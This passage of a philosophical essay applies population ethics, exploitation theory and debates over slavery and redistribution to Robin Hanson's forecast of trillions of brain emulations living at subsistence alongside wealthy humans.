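Others say that the couple violate the child's right not to be a slave, and so wrong him whether or not he is worse off. Parfit objected that a person who is glad to be alive, and who would not exist without the violation, may in effect have waived the right. An unconscious patient who urgently needs heart surgery has a right not to be cut open, but nobody thinks the surgeon who operates wrongs her. The ems' case looks similar, since an em at welfare 1 is glad to exist and would not exist if nobody had paid to create it.

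However, Kavka's puzzle depends on how easily a different decision leads to a different child, whereas engineers can start the same stored mind under a harsh contract or a generous one. So an em can complain, as the slave child cannot, that the lender could have created this very em and charged it less. The lender may answer that nobody would have paid for the hardware at a lower rate. That could be true of the last em worth making, but an em that earns its lender far more than the loan cost has reason to doubt it.

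The appeal to the child's rights also seems to condemn too much. Suppose the parents are slaves with no hope of escape, and any child of theirs will be a slave. Few people would condemn them for having a child, although the child's right is violated just as much. Hallie Liberto avoids this problem by arguing that the wrong is exploitation. The couple who take the $50,000 exploit their child and the enslaved parents don't, though the people who keep them enslaved are still to blame. An em that copies itself in a world of subsistence wages resembles the enslaved parents, unless it takes a cut of the copy's earnings. A human who finances the copy for profit is more like the couple.

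### Do the humans take too much?

Kavka's complaint was partly that the couple "extort" an unfair price for bringing someone into existence. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, develops this into a general account. A doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation exploits the patient, although the patient agrees to the price and gains more than the doctor does. So a deal can be exploitative even if it harms no one and both sides consent. Whether it is depends on how much each side ought to get, not on who gains more. In the example, the ems receive 10 trillion of the 10.1 trillion points that their arrival creates, if existing at welfare 1 counts as a gain of 1, but the humans could still be exploiting them.

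The humans contribute by lending the money for the ems' hardware. Rendall describes a man who throws a rope from the river bank and demands $10,000 from the drowning man he saves. He calls this extortion because the rope cost the rescuer nothing, whereas someone who carries out a dangerous rescue may reasonably expect a reward. An em's lender is closer to the second rescuer because the lender pays for the hardware. Rendall also considers debt fair between generations if the money goes into productive investment that benefits both, and a loan that buys a worker's brain and body is among the most productive investments.

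To judge returns beyond the cost, Rendall borrows a rough standard from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer: the price in a competitive market, at which neither side takes special advantage of the other's weakness. The ems' wage meets this standard almost by definition, since competition drives it down to subsistence. Lenders compete with one another too.

This is a reason to doubt the standard. Rendall argues that if unborn children could shop around for parents, the slave child would easily find a couple who wouldn't sell him. He considers the worry that countless possible children would undercut each other by offering their freedom, and replies that most parents don't want a child on those terms. Parents love their children, but an em's lender wants income, so the possible copies do undercut one another, and this is how wages fall in Hanson's scenario.

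The interest rate raises the same difficulty. Suppose an em borrows 1,000 for its hardware and lenders could earn 45% a year elsewhere, which is how fast the economy grows in Hanson's model. A competitive lender would charge 450 in interest in the first calendar year without taking special advantage of anyone. But capital earns that much only because there are endless cheap workers to combine it with, so the market rate already reflects the ems' weak position.

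Rendall admits that a practice can be normal and still unfair, and mentions the Marxist view that owners of the means of production can take too large a share from the workers who need them. Caplan summed up the forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* pointed out that this amounts to plenty for capital and subsistence for labor, which is what Marx predicted for capitalism.

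In another of Rendall's examples, a poor couple have a daughter who must work from the age of fourteen to help support the family. We don't blame them for having her, but we would if they spent her earnings on luxuries. Humans who retire at welfare 60 on the ems' interest payments look more like a couple who did that. Hanson's plan to tax uploads and compensate the humans who lose their wages raises a similar problem. He observes in a footnote that, counting each copy separately, it would be a tax on the poor paid to the relatively rich. The tax would help make the ems' arrival a gain for every human, and so bring it under Dominance Addition, by taking from the worst off.

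Rendall argues that the ems' acceptance of the terms doesn't settle the question, whether or not an original's consent binds its copies. He gives the example of a housing shortage in which a thousand people apply for ten apartments. If applicants may waive their right to a habitable home, landlords will let the apartments to whoever puts up with the worst conditions. Each tenant is glad to have been able to waive the right, since otherwise somebody else would have the apartment. But landlords do better than they should and tenants as a group do worse, which is why the law forbids such waivers. Lenders who look for the most pliable minds to copy are like landlords who look for the tenants who will put up with the most.

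The comparison is imperfect because there are ten apartments under any rules, but a rule guaranteeing ems better terms would also reduce their number. Many of the ems it was meant to protect would never exist. Rendall's conclusion that a class can be treated unjustly even if no member of it has a complaint is easier to accept when the class has a fixed size.

### Guest workers in the Gulf

In some countries, a small rich group already lives beside a large poor group that gains from being there. About 90 percent of Qatar's residents are foreigners, many of them laborers from South Asia who earn far more than they could at home but far less than Qatari citizens. In November 2014, the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl praised this arrangement in *A Radical Solution to Global Income Inequality*, a New Republic article that urged the United States to become more like Qatar.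 According to International Policy Digest's *The Case for Qatar*, they estimated that global inequality would fall by about a third if rich countries took in poor migrants at Qatar's rate, relative to GDP, and paid them about $5,000 a year. Much of the benefit would come from the money migrants send to their families.

Weyl (2018), in *The openness-equality trade-off in global redistribution*, claims that if rich countries were as open to migrants as the Gulf states, global inequality would fall by more than if they eliminated inequality within their own borders. He finds this trade-off between openness to migrants and equality at home philosophically disturbing. People who refuse to live beside a poorly paid underclass may be keeping those workers in deeper poverty elsewhere.

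Critics of the Gulf system object to employers' power as well as to the pay. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer, and human rights groups have documented employers who kept workers' passports or withheld their wages. Qatar has since loosened its rules. Michael Walzer's objection in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) would apply even to generous employers. He argued that a state that admits guest workers but never offers them citizenship subjects them to a kind of tyranny, because they live under laws they have no part in making. The University of Chicago Law School's *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market* describes Posner and Weyl's later proposal to let ordinary people sponsor guest workers, with income for both. That would spread the profits among more citizens, but it wouldn't meet Walzer's objection.

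Like the migrants, the ems accept low pay for a reason and make rich people richer. But Weyl's main argument does not apply to ems. The migrants would have existed anyway and been poorer, so hiring them lifts them out of poverty. Creating ems adds trillions of people at 1 to a world in which everyone lives at 50, which lifts no one out of poverty and increases the inequality that Gulf migration is supposed to reduce. The ems are better off than they would otherwise have been only if existence can benefit someone, which is disputed.

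Ems would also have less to fall back on. A migrant who can't stand the work may be able to go home, perhaps with savings, while an em that quits must find some other way to pay for the hardware it runs on. Governments can defend denying migrants the vote by pointing out that they are citizens of another country. Ems would have no other country, and they would make up 99.9% of the people. Someone who thinks Qatar treats its migrants unjustly has even more reason to object to a world where ems have no political rights. But if ems had the vote, they could outvote the humans a thousand to one, and the humans' income would continue only as long as the ems allowed it.

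### Would the ems be slaves?

Caplan doubts that ems would bargain over terms at all. He expects "a large majority" of them to be effectively slaves with little human personality (Caplan 2016). He argues that most people would not see ems as human, and so neither would the law. On Econlib (2016), he predicted that humans would treat ems worse than other mammals, more like characters in a video game. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in, and self-interest would lead them to copy docile people and own the copies.

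Caplan thinks masters in the past held back because they didn't know how much each slave could produce. A slave owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill 90% of his slaves, many of whom were doing their best. Copying would remove this problem, because an owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, see what they achieve under threat of death, and then threaten all the other copies with pain if they did less. Caplan sees little reason to expect this control to weaken later, because the cost of treating ems kindly would grow with their number and docile workers wouldn't organize a revolt.

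Peter McCluskey, a reader, objected that the owners would know less than Caplan assumes. A human who checked on ordinary ems once a day would leave them alone for about three of their years at a time, like a ship's captain on a long voyage centuries ago. The day-to-day supervisors would have to be ems, and McCluskey expects em managers to feel for their workers as human managers do.

Caplan had set out his reasons in reply to Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, where Hanson reviewed the economic literature on slavery and found no rationale for the prediction. Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate rights that someone else could own. Galley slaves had lost all three. Many enslaved domestic and skilled workers kept some freedom and could earn money, sometimes enough to buy themselves out. A debtor owes payments but chooses where to live and work.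 Total control suits simple physical labor, but most ems would do complex jobs in which motivation matters and sabotage is easy, so Hanson thinks "debt should be good enough" for the people who finance them.

Hanson also points out that the first scans would destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to Caplan's reasons, he concludes that the first people scanned either expect their ems to be treated decently or are killed against their will. He expects volunteers with high incomes, in a world that forbids slavery. This is a good reason to think that em society would not begin with slavery, but it is little evidence about later generations, and Hanson concedes that he can't offer much assurance that attitudes won't change. If the law ever allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job in which slaves were more productive.

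Hanson's historical evidence is weaker than he suggests. He says slaves were usually a minority, at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The figure for the South is far too low, since the 1860 census counted nearly 4 million slaves among some 12 million people in the slave states, or about a third. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, also complains that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements are wrong.

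The economics of subsistence supports Hanson better than the history does, because owning ems would bring in almost nothing once free ems accept wages close to upkeep. Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought* also subtracts the cost of managing slaves from an owner's income. A reader of Hanson's post imagines ems who earn 0.1% more than subsistence. At that wage, an owner who spent 0.1% of an em's upkeep on monitoring would have no surplus left.

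But this doesn't rule out slavery where threats make workers produce more, and Hanson allows that such jobs would probably exist. He says about 0.3% of people today are in slavery, mostly debt bondage. If the same share of the 10 trillion ems were slaves, there would be 30 billion of them, three times the number of humans in the example. Hanson also writes that the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the more they resemble slaves. Ems that owe money for the hardware they run on could therefore be legally free and still have few ways to leave.

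In 1994 Hanson advised humans to let uploads share their institutions, and not to treat them as property, in order to prevent a revolt. This gives humans a selfish reason to treat ems well, but the reason disappears if Caplan is right that ems would be docile. Owners who bred obedient enough workers would not have to fear a revolt, even though the workers would need protection just as much.

Caplan calls his own forecast a great outcome because he doubts that ems would be conscious. He says they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. If he is wrong, the outcome he forecasts would be an enormous injustice.

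### Worse, or only wrong to bring about

Two versions of the mixed world could contain the same people at the same welfare levels. In the first, the ems borrowed on fair terms and may leave any job. In the second, humans own the ems, who live just as well because they have cheerful temperaments. The two versions rank equally under any formula based only on welfare. Someone who thinks injustice is bad in itself can say that the second is worse, even though nobody in it has lower welfare.

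Calling the second version worse than the human-only world takes a further step. Suppose that wronging an em counts against the world as much as losing q points of welfare. The mixed world has 10.1 trillion more points than the human-only world, so if humans wrong all 10 trillion ems, the mixed world is worse when q is above 1.01. The wrong to each em must then outweigh everything good in its life. If humans wrong only the 30 billion slaves, q must be above about 337.

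Huemer's Modal Pareto Principle is compatible with ranking the unjust mixed world below the human-only world. The humans prefer the mixed world, and so do the ems, if they would rather live as slaves at welfare level 1 than not exist. But the principle implies only that the mixed world is better with respect to utility, so injustice could still make it worse overall. Anyone who ranks it lower because of injustice must still accept that a world can be worse even though everyone who would live in either world prefers it. Rendall accepts something close to this when he calls such exploitation "impersonally unjust".

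Alternatively, the mixed world may be better, but it may be wrong to bring it about. Parfit notes that when he calls an outcome worse, he is not using the word in the sense that applies to agents and their acts. Many people would say that Kavka's couple acted terribly, but not that it would be better if their son had never lived. They could say the same of people who created ems to own them. Humans who came later would not share the blame for creating the ems, but they would have to decide whether they could justly go on living on the income from the ems' work.

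James Woodward argues that we can wrong people without making them worse off. In his example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. Smith is alive because of the refusal, but the agent still wronged him.

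## Would sharing the humans' wealth, or making fewer ems, be better?

Humans who feel uneasy about living on the ems' interest payments could share their wealth. In Parfit's paradox, this is the move from A+ to B, where everyone lives at the same level. Hanson doesn't forecast such sharing, but people who welcome the ems' arrival have reason to ask whether it would improve the world further. If they think it would, they may have to rank a world of people near subsistence above the human-only world.

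### Equal shares

Suppose welfare can be transferred between people without loss. Dividing the mixed world's 10.6 trillion points equally among its 10.01 trillion people would give each about 1.06. Every human would fall from 60 to 1.06, and every em would rise from 1 to 1.06.

This step is easier to refuse than Parfit's. In the figures for his populations, each better-off person lost 8 points and each worse-off person gained 12, in groups of equal size. Here the ems gain only as much in total as the humans lose, and a thousand ems gaining 0.06 each balance one human losing 59. Someone can refuse this step without being an elitist, by doubting that any number of tiny gains can make up for such a large loss. *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) states the paradox using Arrhenius's principle that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with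 a lower average. That principle doesn't apply here, because the averages are the same.

In practice people would share money, and money does more for someone who has little. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. Suppose that

welfare = 10 × ln(c)

where c is a person's consumption divided by the amount that makes a life neutral. Welfare is then zero when c is 1. The factor of 10 sets the scale, and it suits the example, since c is 148 for a human at 50, 403 for a human at 60 and about 1.1 for an em at 1.

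If a neutral life costs the same for humans and ems, equal sharing gives everyone 1.5 times the neutral amount, for a welfare of 4.1. Each human loses 56 points, and the thousand ems per human gain about 3,100 points in total. Arrhenius's principle now applies, and the case for sharing is much stronger.

An em probably needs far fewer resources than a human to live a neutral life. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers the possibility that the energy needed to support one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio of 120 to 1, sharing the humans' consumption would benefit ems so much that it could put everyone at about 38.

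| How people share | Everyone's welfare after sharing | Population if copying then brings welfare down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare passes one for one | 1.06 | 10.6 trillion |
| Money, with equal living costs | 4.1 | 13.7 trillion |
| Money, with human living costs 120 times higher | 38 | 447 trillion |

None of these levels would last if copying continued. Ems agreed to make copies that would live at 1, so if every new copy also receives a share, they will keep making copies until the shares shrink and everyone is back at 1. The transfer would then fund more ems instead of better lives. Shulman and Bostrom say that such population growth would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". A fund that could pay each of 10 billion humans 100 dollars a day could pay each member of the mixed population only 10 cents a day, which humans could not live on.

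Anyone who accepts both the ems' arrival and one-for-one sharing as improvements must rank 10.01 trillion people at 1.06 above 10 billion at 50, if "better than" is transitive. Sharing money gives a less extreme result, and many people would gladly rank 10 trillion lives at 38 above 10 billion at 50. But the same two steps, adding more ems at 1 and sharing again, can be repeated until everyone lives close to 1.

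### Rejecting the mixed world

One way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that the ems' arrival was an improvement. Rendall's sweatshop argument, from the 2012 version of his paper, implies that the mixed world is worse than the human-only world because the ems' presence gives the humans good reason to share until everyone lives near subsistence.

Rendall applies this only to lives below a threshold of sufficiency. Above the threshold he accepts both of Parfit's steps, so he could welcome ems with welfare 30 and still object to ems with welfare 1. He cites James Griffin's suggestion that we stop at the point where people can no longer appreciate beauty, form deep relationships or accomplish anything beyond staying alive. Hanson's ems tend to be married, take pride in their work and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places. They might therefore be above Griffin's threshold, which would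 be a reason to doubt that their welfare is 1.

Shulman and Bostrom report Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have a moral reason not to create beings with stronger claims to resources than their own, because humans would then have to hand over what they have. A commenter in an online discussion went further and argued that adding people makes the world worse even if nobody can ever help them. He said he would not press a button that created part-time slaves with lives just worth living, along with an unstoppable AI that prevented anyone from sharing with them.

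The commenter admitted that his view had an odd consequence. If there are aliens much richer than we are, we may be harming them whenever we have children, because they would owe those children help. Another participant pointed out that people in poor countries would also have a reason not to have children, since richer people would owe the children help. It seems wrong to count a duty to help someone as a harm caused by that person's existence, especially when the people with the duty are as rich as the humans in the mixed world. People who reject the mixed world for this reason must also reject Dominance Addition, because every human there is 10 points better off.

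### Rankings that go in a circle

In the *Journal of Philosophy* version of his paper, Rendall calls it "pointless, if not downright perverse" to prefer the world without the extra people for the sake of an equality that benefits nobody. He also shows how plausible premises can together lead to a circular ranking.

His method is to ask which lives you would prefer to live through, one after another. If you would choose a single life at 50 over any number of lives at 1.06, the human-only world is better than the equal world. Everyone within each of these worlds is equally well off, so your choice doesn't favor one group over another. The test can't rank the mixed and equal worlds in this way because, although you would rather have a human's life at 60 than any number of lives at 1.06, 99.9% of the people in the mixed world are not humans.

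Rendall compares this to opera and beer. Suppose every Italian would rather see one opera than have any amount of beer. A government that wants to please Italians should buy everyone an opera ticket, but it shouldn't take away everyone's beer money so that one more person can go. Likewise, a life at 60 may be better than any number of lives at 1.06, but that isn't a reason to keep a few people at 60 and let everyone else go without.

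The ranking then goes in a circle. Adding the ems makes nobody worse off, and sharing the humans' wealth with them improves the mixed world, but the human-only world is better than the world after sharing.

People who count only those who exist in both of the worlds being compared reach the same circular ranking. They prefer the mixed world to the human-only world because only the humans count, and each gains 10 points from the ems' arrival. They prefer the equal world to the mixed world because everyone counts, and the ems gain more than the humans lose if people share money and have the same living costs. But they prefer the human-only world to the equal world because only the humans count again, and the humans are about 46 points better off in the human-only world.

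Temkin thinks that "better than" can be circular like this, because different considerations may matter when comparing different pairs of outcomes. The usual objection is that someone with a circular ranking could pay to exchange each world for a better one and end up back where they started, but poorer. Here they could not complete the circle once the ems existed, because going back to the human-only world would mean ending 10 trillion lives. The circle is still a problem for people deciding whether to create ems. On Temkin's view, they might reasonably create ems if they expect the humans to keep their wealth, and refuse if they expect the humans to share it. It seems strange that the humans' expected generosity could be a reason not to create the ems who would benefit from it.

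### Worlds that are on a par

Parfit's idea that A+ may be neither better nor worse than A, nor equally good, could also apply to the mixed world, and he relied on it more heavily in his later work. Nebel explains it by comparing two geniuses, Einstein and Bach. Perhaps neither was the greater genius. But if they were exactly equal, just finishing *The Art of the Fugue* would have made Bach the greater one, and that seems wrong too. Philosophers call such things "on a par", or imprecisely equal.

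If the human-only and mixed worlds are on a par, the equal world can be better than the mixed world without being better than the human-only world. In the same way, a slightly improved Bach can be a greater genius than the real Bach without being a greater genius than Einstein. This blocks the argument that the equal world must be best.

But if the human-only world is on a par with the mixed world, and the equal world is better than the mixed world, then the human-only world can't be better than the equal world. If it were, it would also be better than the mixed world. Parity is more useful in a long sequence such as Parfit's, from A to Z, because each world could be on a par with the next and the first could still be better than the last. But the ems' arrival takes us from a world at 50 to one where almost everyone lives at 1 in a single step.

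The theories with a range of critical levels, which left the human-only and mixed worlds unranked, are one way to make this idea precise. Nebel points out that they imply what he calls the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, that for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of mediocre lives would not be worse. With a range from 0 to 5, the human-only world is not better than a world of 10.01 trillion people at 1.06. A range starting above 1.01 would make the human-only world better than both others, but theories with such a range imply Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion.

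Nebel also objects, following Broome, that a difference in numbers alone cannot explain why two worlds are on a par. Broome contrasts population cases with the case of Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and looking after his mother. Plausibly, neither choice was better, because patriotism and love are different values that can't be compared exactly. Adding good lives, however, doesn't seem to make a world worse in any way, so there is nothing to weigh against the gain.

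The forecast resembles the student's choice more closely than Broome's examples do. The mixed world has more welfare, but the human-only world has no inequality between rich and poor. Someone who thinks both matter, but can't say how much weight to give equality, has a reason to call the worlds on a par. Someone who doesn't care about equality, or who has settled on a weight for it, has no such reason.

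Nebel prefers a view on which no population of people with lives barely worth living can contain as much welfare as a population of people with excellent lives. If lives at 50 and 60 are excellent and lives at 1.06 are barely worth living, this view gives the ranking that best suits Hanson's forecast. The mixed world is better than the human-only world because the humans gain, and the human-only world is better than the equal world because nobody in the equal world has an excellent life. This ranking is consistent, and it blocks the argument because sharing the wealth would make the mixed world worse.

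Parfit rejected such views as elitist. Huemer objects that on these views it might matter more to let a few people hear Mozart than to give millions of people food, shelter and medical care. Rendall replies that the objection doesn't apply when we compare a small, well-off population with a large, poor one, because nobody in the well-off population needs food or shelter. This reply doesn't help a defender of the mixed world, because 10 trillion ems there would benefit from what the humans keep.

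### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer would accept that 10.01 trillion people at welfare 1.06 are better than 10 billion at 50, because he holds that worthwhile lives are good and that more of a good thing is better. Totalists agree with this ranking. But if the ems gain exactly as much welfare as the humans lose, totalists have no reason to prefer the equal world to the mixed one, since the totals are the same.

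Huemer can accept the ranking without favoring either world over every alternative. All the comparisons so far take the number of ems as given, but the resources that support 10 trillion ems at subsistence could support fewer ems at a higher standard of living.

### The best number of ems

Suppose that a fixed budget C pays for N ems, with C measured in units of the amount that makes one em's life neutral. Each em then consumes C/N times the neutral amount, and by the formula above their total welfare is

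T = 10 × N × ln(C/N)

Adding ems increases N but reduces each em's share, C/N. As N grows, T changes at a rate of 10 × [ln(C/N) − 1], which is zero when ln(C/N) is 1. T is therefore highest when each em consumes e (about 2.7) times the neutral amount.

An em consuming c takes that much from the others, and each unit they lose lowers their combined welfare by 10/c points, so adding an em always lowers the others' welfare by 10 points. The total rises only if the new em's welfare is above 10. At 1.1 times the neutral amount, a new em has about 1 point of welfare, so adding it lowers the total by about 9.

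The table uses a budget large enough to support 11 trillion neutral lives.

| Ems | Consumption as a multiple of the neutral amount | Welfare of each em | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.1 | 0.95 | 9.5 trillion |
| 8 trillion | 1.4 | 3.2 | 25 trillion |
| 4 trillion | 2.7 | 10 | 40 trillion |
| 2 trillion | 5.5 | 17 | 34 trillion |
| 100 billion | 110 | 47 | 4.7 trillion |

Having 4 trillion ems instead of 10 trillion makes total welfare more than four times as large. Totalists, averagists, and egalitarians who care about the gap between ems and humans all prefer the smaller number. Hanson's criterion, how many creatures find their lives worth living, favors the larger number. So does a strong enough priority for the worst-off. If we take the fourth root of each em's welfare before adding, the sum is 9.9 trillion for 10 trillion ems and 7.1 trillion for 4 trillion. With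 square roots, the smaller number is still better.

This result depends on the factor of 10 in the formula. With a factor of 1, an em with a welfare of 1 would already consume 2.7 times the neutral amount, and the forecast's ems would be at the best level. But a human with a welfare of 60 would need to consume about 10²⁶ times the neutral amount, which is not plausible for any economy.

A fixed budget is also unrealistic, because ems produce much of what they consume. In Hanson's growth model, total wages are a fixed share of output, so if the exponent on labor is ½ and the other inputs don't change, cutting the number of ems from 10 trillion to 4 trillion would reduce their total wages by about 37%. Each em would then consume about 1.7 times the neutral amount, for a welfare of 5.5. Their total welfare would be 22 trillion, still more than twice that of the 10 trillion ems. The humans would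 also get 37% less from their capital, which would lower their welfare from 60 to about 55, still higher than in the human-only world.

This doesn't solve Parfit's paradox, since a world of 10 trillion ems at 1 may still be better than the human-only world even if a third world is better than both. But the optimum matters for the forecast, because most people who are repelled by 10 trillion subsistence lives don't have to choose between those lives and no ems at all.

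### Who would limit the copies?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Hanson that he would have wanted our ancestors' lives to be better, not more numerous. He said he would happily accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or any copy of himself if that would avoid the Malthusian future. He wanted more excitement, freedom and fun, even if that meant fewer lives.

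Hanson replied that his analysis could help Armstrong find policies to push the future that way, since a forecast with little regulation is the usual starting point for judging the effects of regulation. But he thought people overestimate their influence on such large changes. Limiting copies would need global coordination and strong surveillance. In the 1994 essay, Hanson argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on uploads would only delay them until some country went ahead, and that some people would copy uploads secretly.

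He said much the same about minimum wages for ems in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. Places that adopted them would be at a disadvantage against places that did not, and the further the minimum rose above the market wage, the more eager employers would be to make hidden copies of themselves to evade it. He thought enforcing such a law might take draconian measures.

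A limit on copies might not help the ems by itself. Suppose a government issued 4 trillion permits and sold them to lenders. Ems would still compete to be copied, and lenders could still choose those willing to live at 1. The permit holders would then receive the extra income that scarce workers earn. To raise the ems' welfare, the government would also have to enforce minimum terms or give the permits to the ems.

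Hanson said in an online discussion that universal abundance requires people to coordinate strong limits on population growth. He said this meant abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet exist. Armstrong could answer that an em nobody creates isn't poor, and Blackorby and his colleagues would agree. But an existing em that was refused permission to copy itself would have a more ordinary complaint, because most people regard having children as a basic freedom.

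Shulman and Bostrom compare this with how humans would behave in a similar position. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would probably restrict reproduction, because otherwise the welfare system would quickly go bankrupt. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support their children, or apply for permits. If people could make exact copies of themselves, they might have to share their vote with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if we would accept such rules for ourselves, we may be able to apply them to digital minds.

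Another suggestion, from a commenter in an online discussion, is to give each family of copies one vote and one basic income. Each new copy would then divide the family's income further, so the transfer would no longer pay for more ems. But most ems would belong to the families that copied themselves the most, and those families would have the least income per member. Another commenter expected the result to look much like the world now, with a few very rich individuals and a poor majority.

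### Taxes on ems and taxes on humans

Hanson admitted that his 1994 tax on uploads would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich, and by the welfare formula above, the ems would lose far more than the humans would gain. With equal living costs, a 1% tax on the ems' consumption lowers each em's welfare by 0.1 points, for a total loss of a trillion points. If humans share the revenue equally, each gains about 0.27 points, or 2.7 billion in all.

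The losses outweigh the gains even if all the money goes to people in need. Suppose 2.5 billion humans own nothing and live at welfare 0. The same revenue would raise them to about 38, a gain of 95 billion points, which is less than a tenth of what the ems lose. The other 7.5 billion humans could raise the same amount by giving up less than 4% of their consumption, which would lower their total welfare by under 3 billion points.

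If we count each family of copies as one unit, the ems no longer look poor. A family of 10 billion copies at subsistence consumes about 11 billion times the neutral amount, compared with 403 times for a human in the mixed world. Hanson says in his book that inequality between a nation's families has led to redistribution more often than other kinds of inequality, and that redistributing between em families on this basis would take from poor individuals and give to rich ones.

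The ems might not bear the tax for long. An original agrees to be copied only if the copy can earn enough to live on, so with a tax on copies, lenders could finance ems only for jobs that pay enough to cover it. The economy would then have fewer ems, each living about as well as before, and the tax would fall on the owners of the machines and land that the additional ems would have worked with, most of whom are humans. A permanent tax would therefore limit copying, but it would raise the ems' welfare only if the government spent the money on them without also paying for new copies.

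In his blog post *Em Redistribution*, Hanson considers what would happen if existing welfare systems included both humans and ems. Since typical ems have less money than the poorest humans, he expects that money would move from humans to ems overall. A system might adjust for ems' lower cost of living, but it could then save money by encouraging, or even requiring, people who need help to become ems. A human who had refused to upload might have to choose between uploading and losing their income.

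Hanson also describes how transfers from richer to poorer ems could go from the descendants of less successful humans to those of more successful ones. Humans with few copies would tend to give each of them plenty of money, whereas the most sought-after humans would have huge families of copies on subsistence wages. An egalitarian who cares about individual ems would not see this as an objection to the transfers, because a poor em is no better off for belonging to a large family. It matters only to people who think of success as belonging to the whole family.

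### Dividing the future's resources

Shulman and Bostrom ask how humans should share resources with digital minds that can get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. A simple utilitarian would give everything to the digital minds and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful, while humans who cared only about themselves would keep everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare both options with giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans.

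They say this compromise is about 99.99% as good for a totalist as giving everything to digital minds. For humans it may be over 90% as good as keeping everything, because the economy would be so large. They therefore find it attractive to make both extremes less likely and the compromise more likely. The compromise protects against moral mistakes, respects people's different views, and could help to avoid conflict.

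The figure for humans depends on how quickly extra wealth stops improving human lives. Suppose the whole economy could give every human a billion times the neutral amount. By the logarithmic formula, humans would have a welfare of 207 if they kept everything and 115 if they kept 0.01%. That is only 56% as much, though still more than twice the level of the human-only world. A figure above 90% makes more sense if human welfare has a ceiling.

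The mixed world is not yet rich enough for this division. If humans and ems have the same living costs, humans account for about 27% of consumption there, and cutting their share to 0.01% would leave them far below the neutral level. The economy would have to be about 2,700 times larger for 0.01% of it to keep every human at 60. That requires between 11 and 12 doublings, which would take roughly a year if the economy doubles every month, or 17 years if it doubles every 18 months.

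Shulman and Bostrom are describing minds that live extremely well on few resources, not ems at subsistence. If lenders kept copying ems until their welfare fell to 1, giving ems 99.99% of resources would produce a vast number of lives barely worth living. By the formula above, the same resources could produce four times as much total welfare with fewer ems, so a totalist should care at least as much about limiting copying as about the humans' share.

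Humans would also find it hard to justify keeping a special share. Shulman and Bostrom accept the principle that beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Some digital minds may differ from humans in ways that justify different treatment, but Shulman and Bostrom say whole brain emulations are too similar to humans for this argument to apply. They suggest that humans' privileges could still be defensible as a practical compromise, and compare them with the support societies give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

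The compromise would last only if the digital minds kept to it after they vastly outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold the arrangement. They worry that designing people to consent may be wrong, since many people who accept teaching children to respect their parents would object to genetically engineering children to do so. Lenders could avoid designing ems this way by finding humans who already respect other people's property and copying them.
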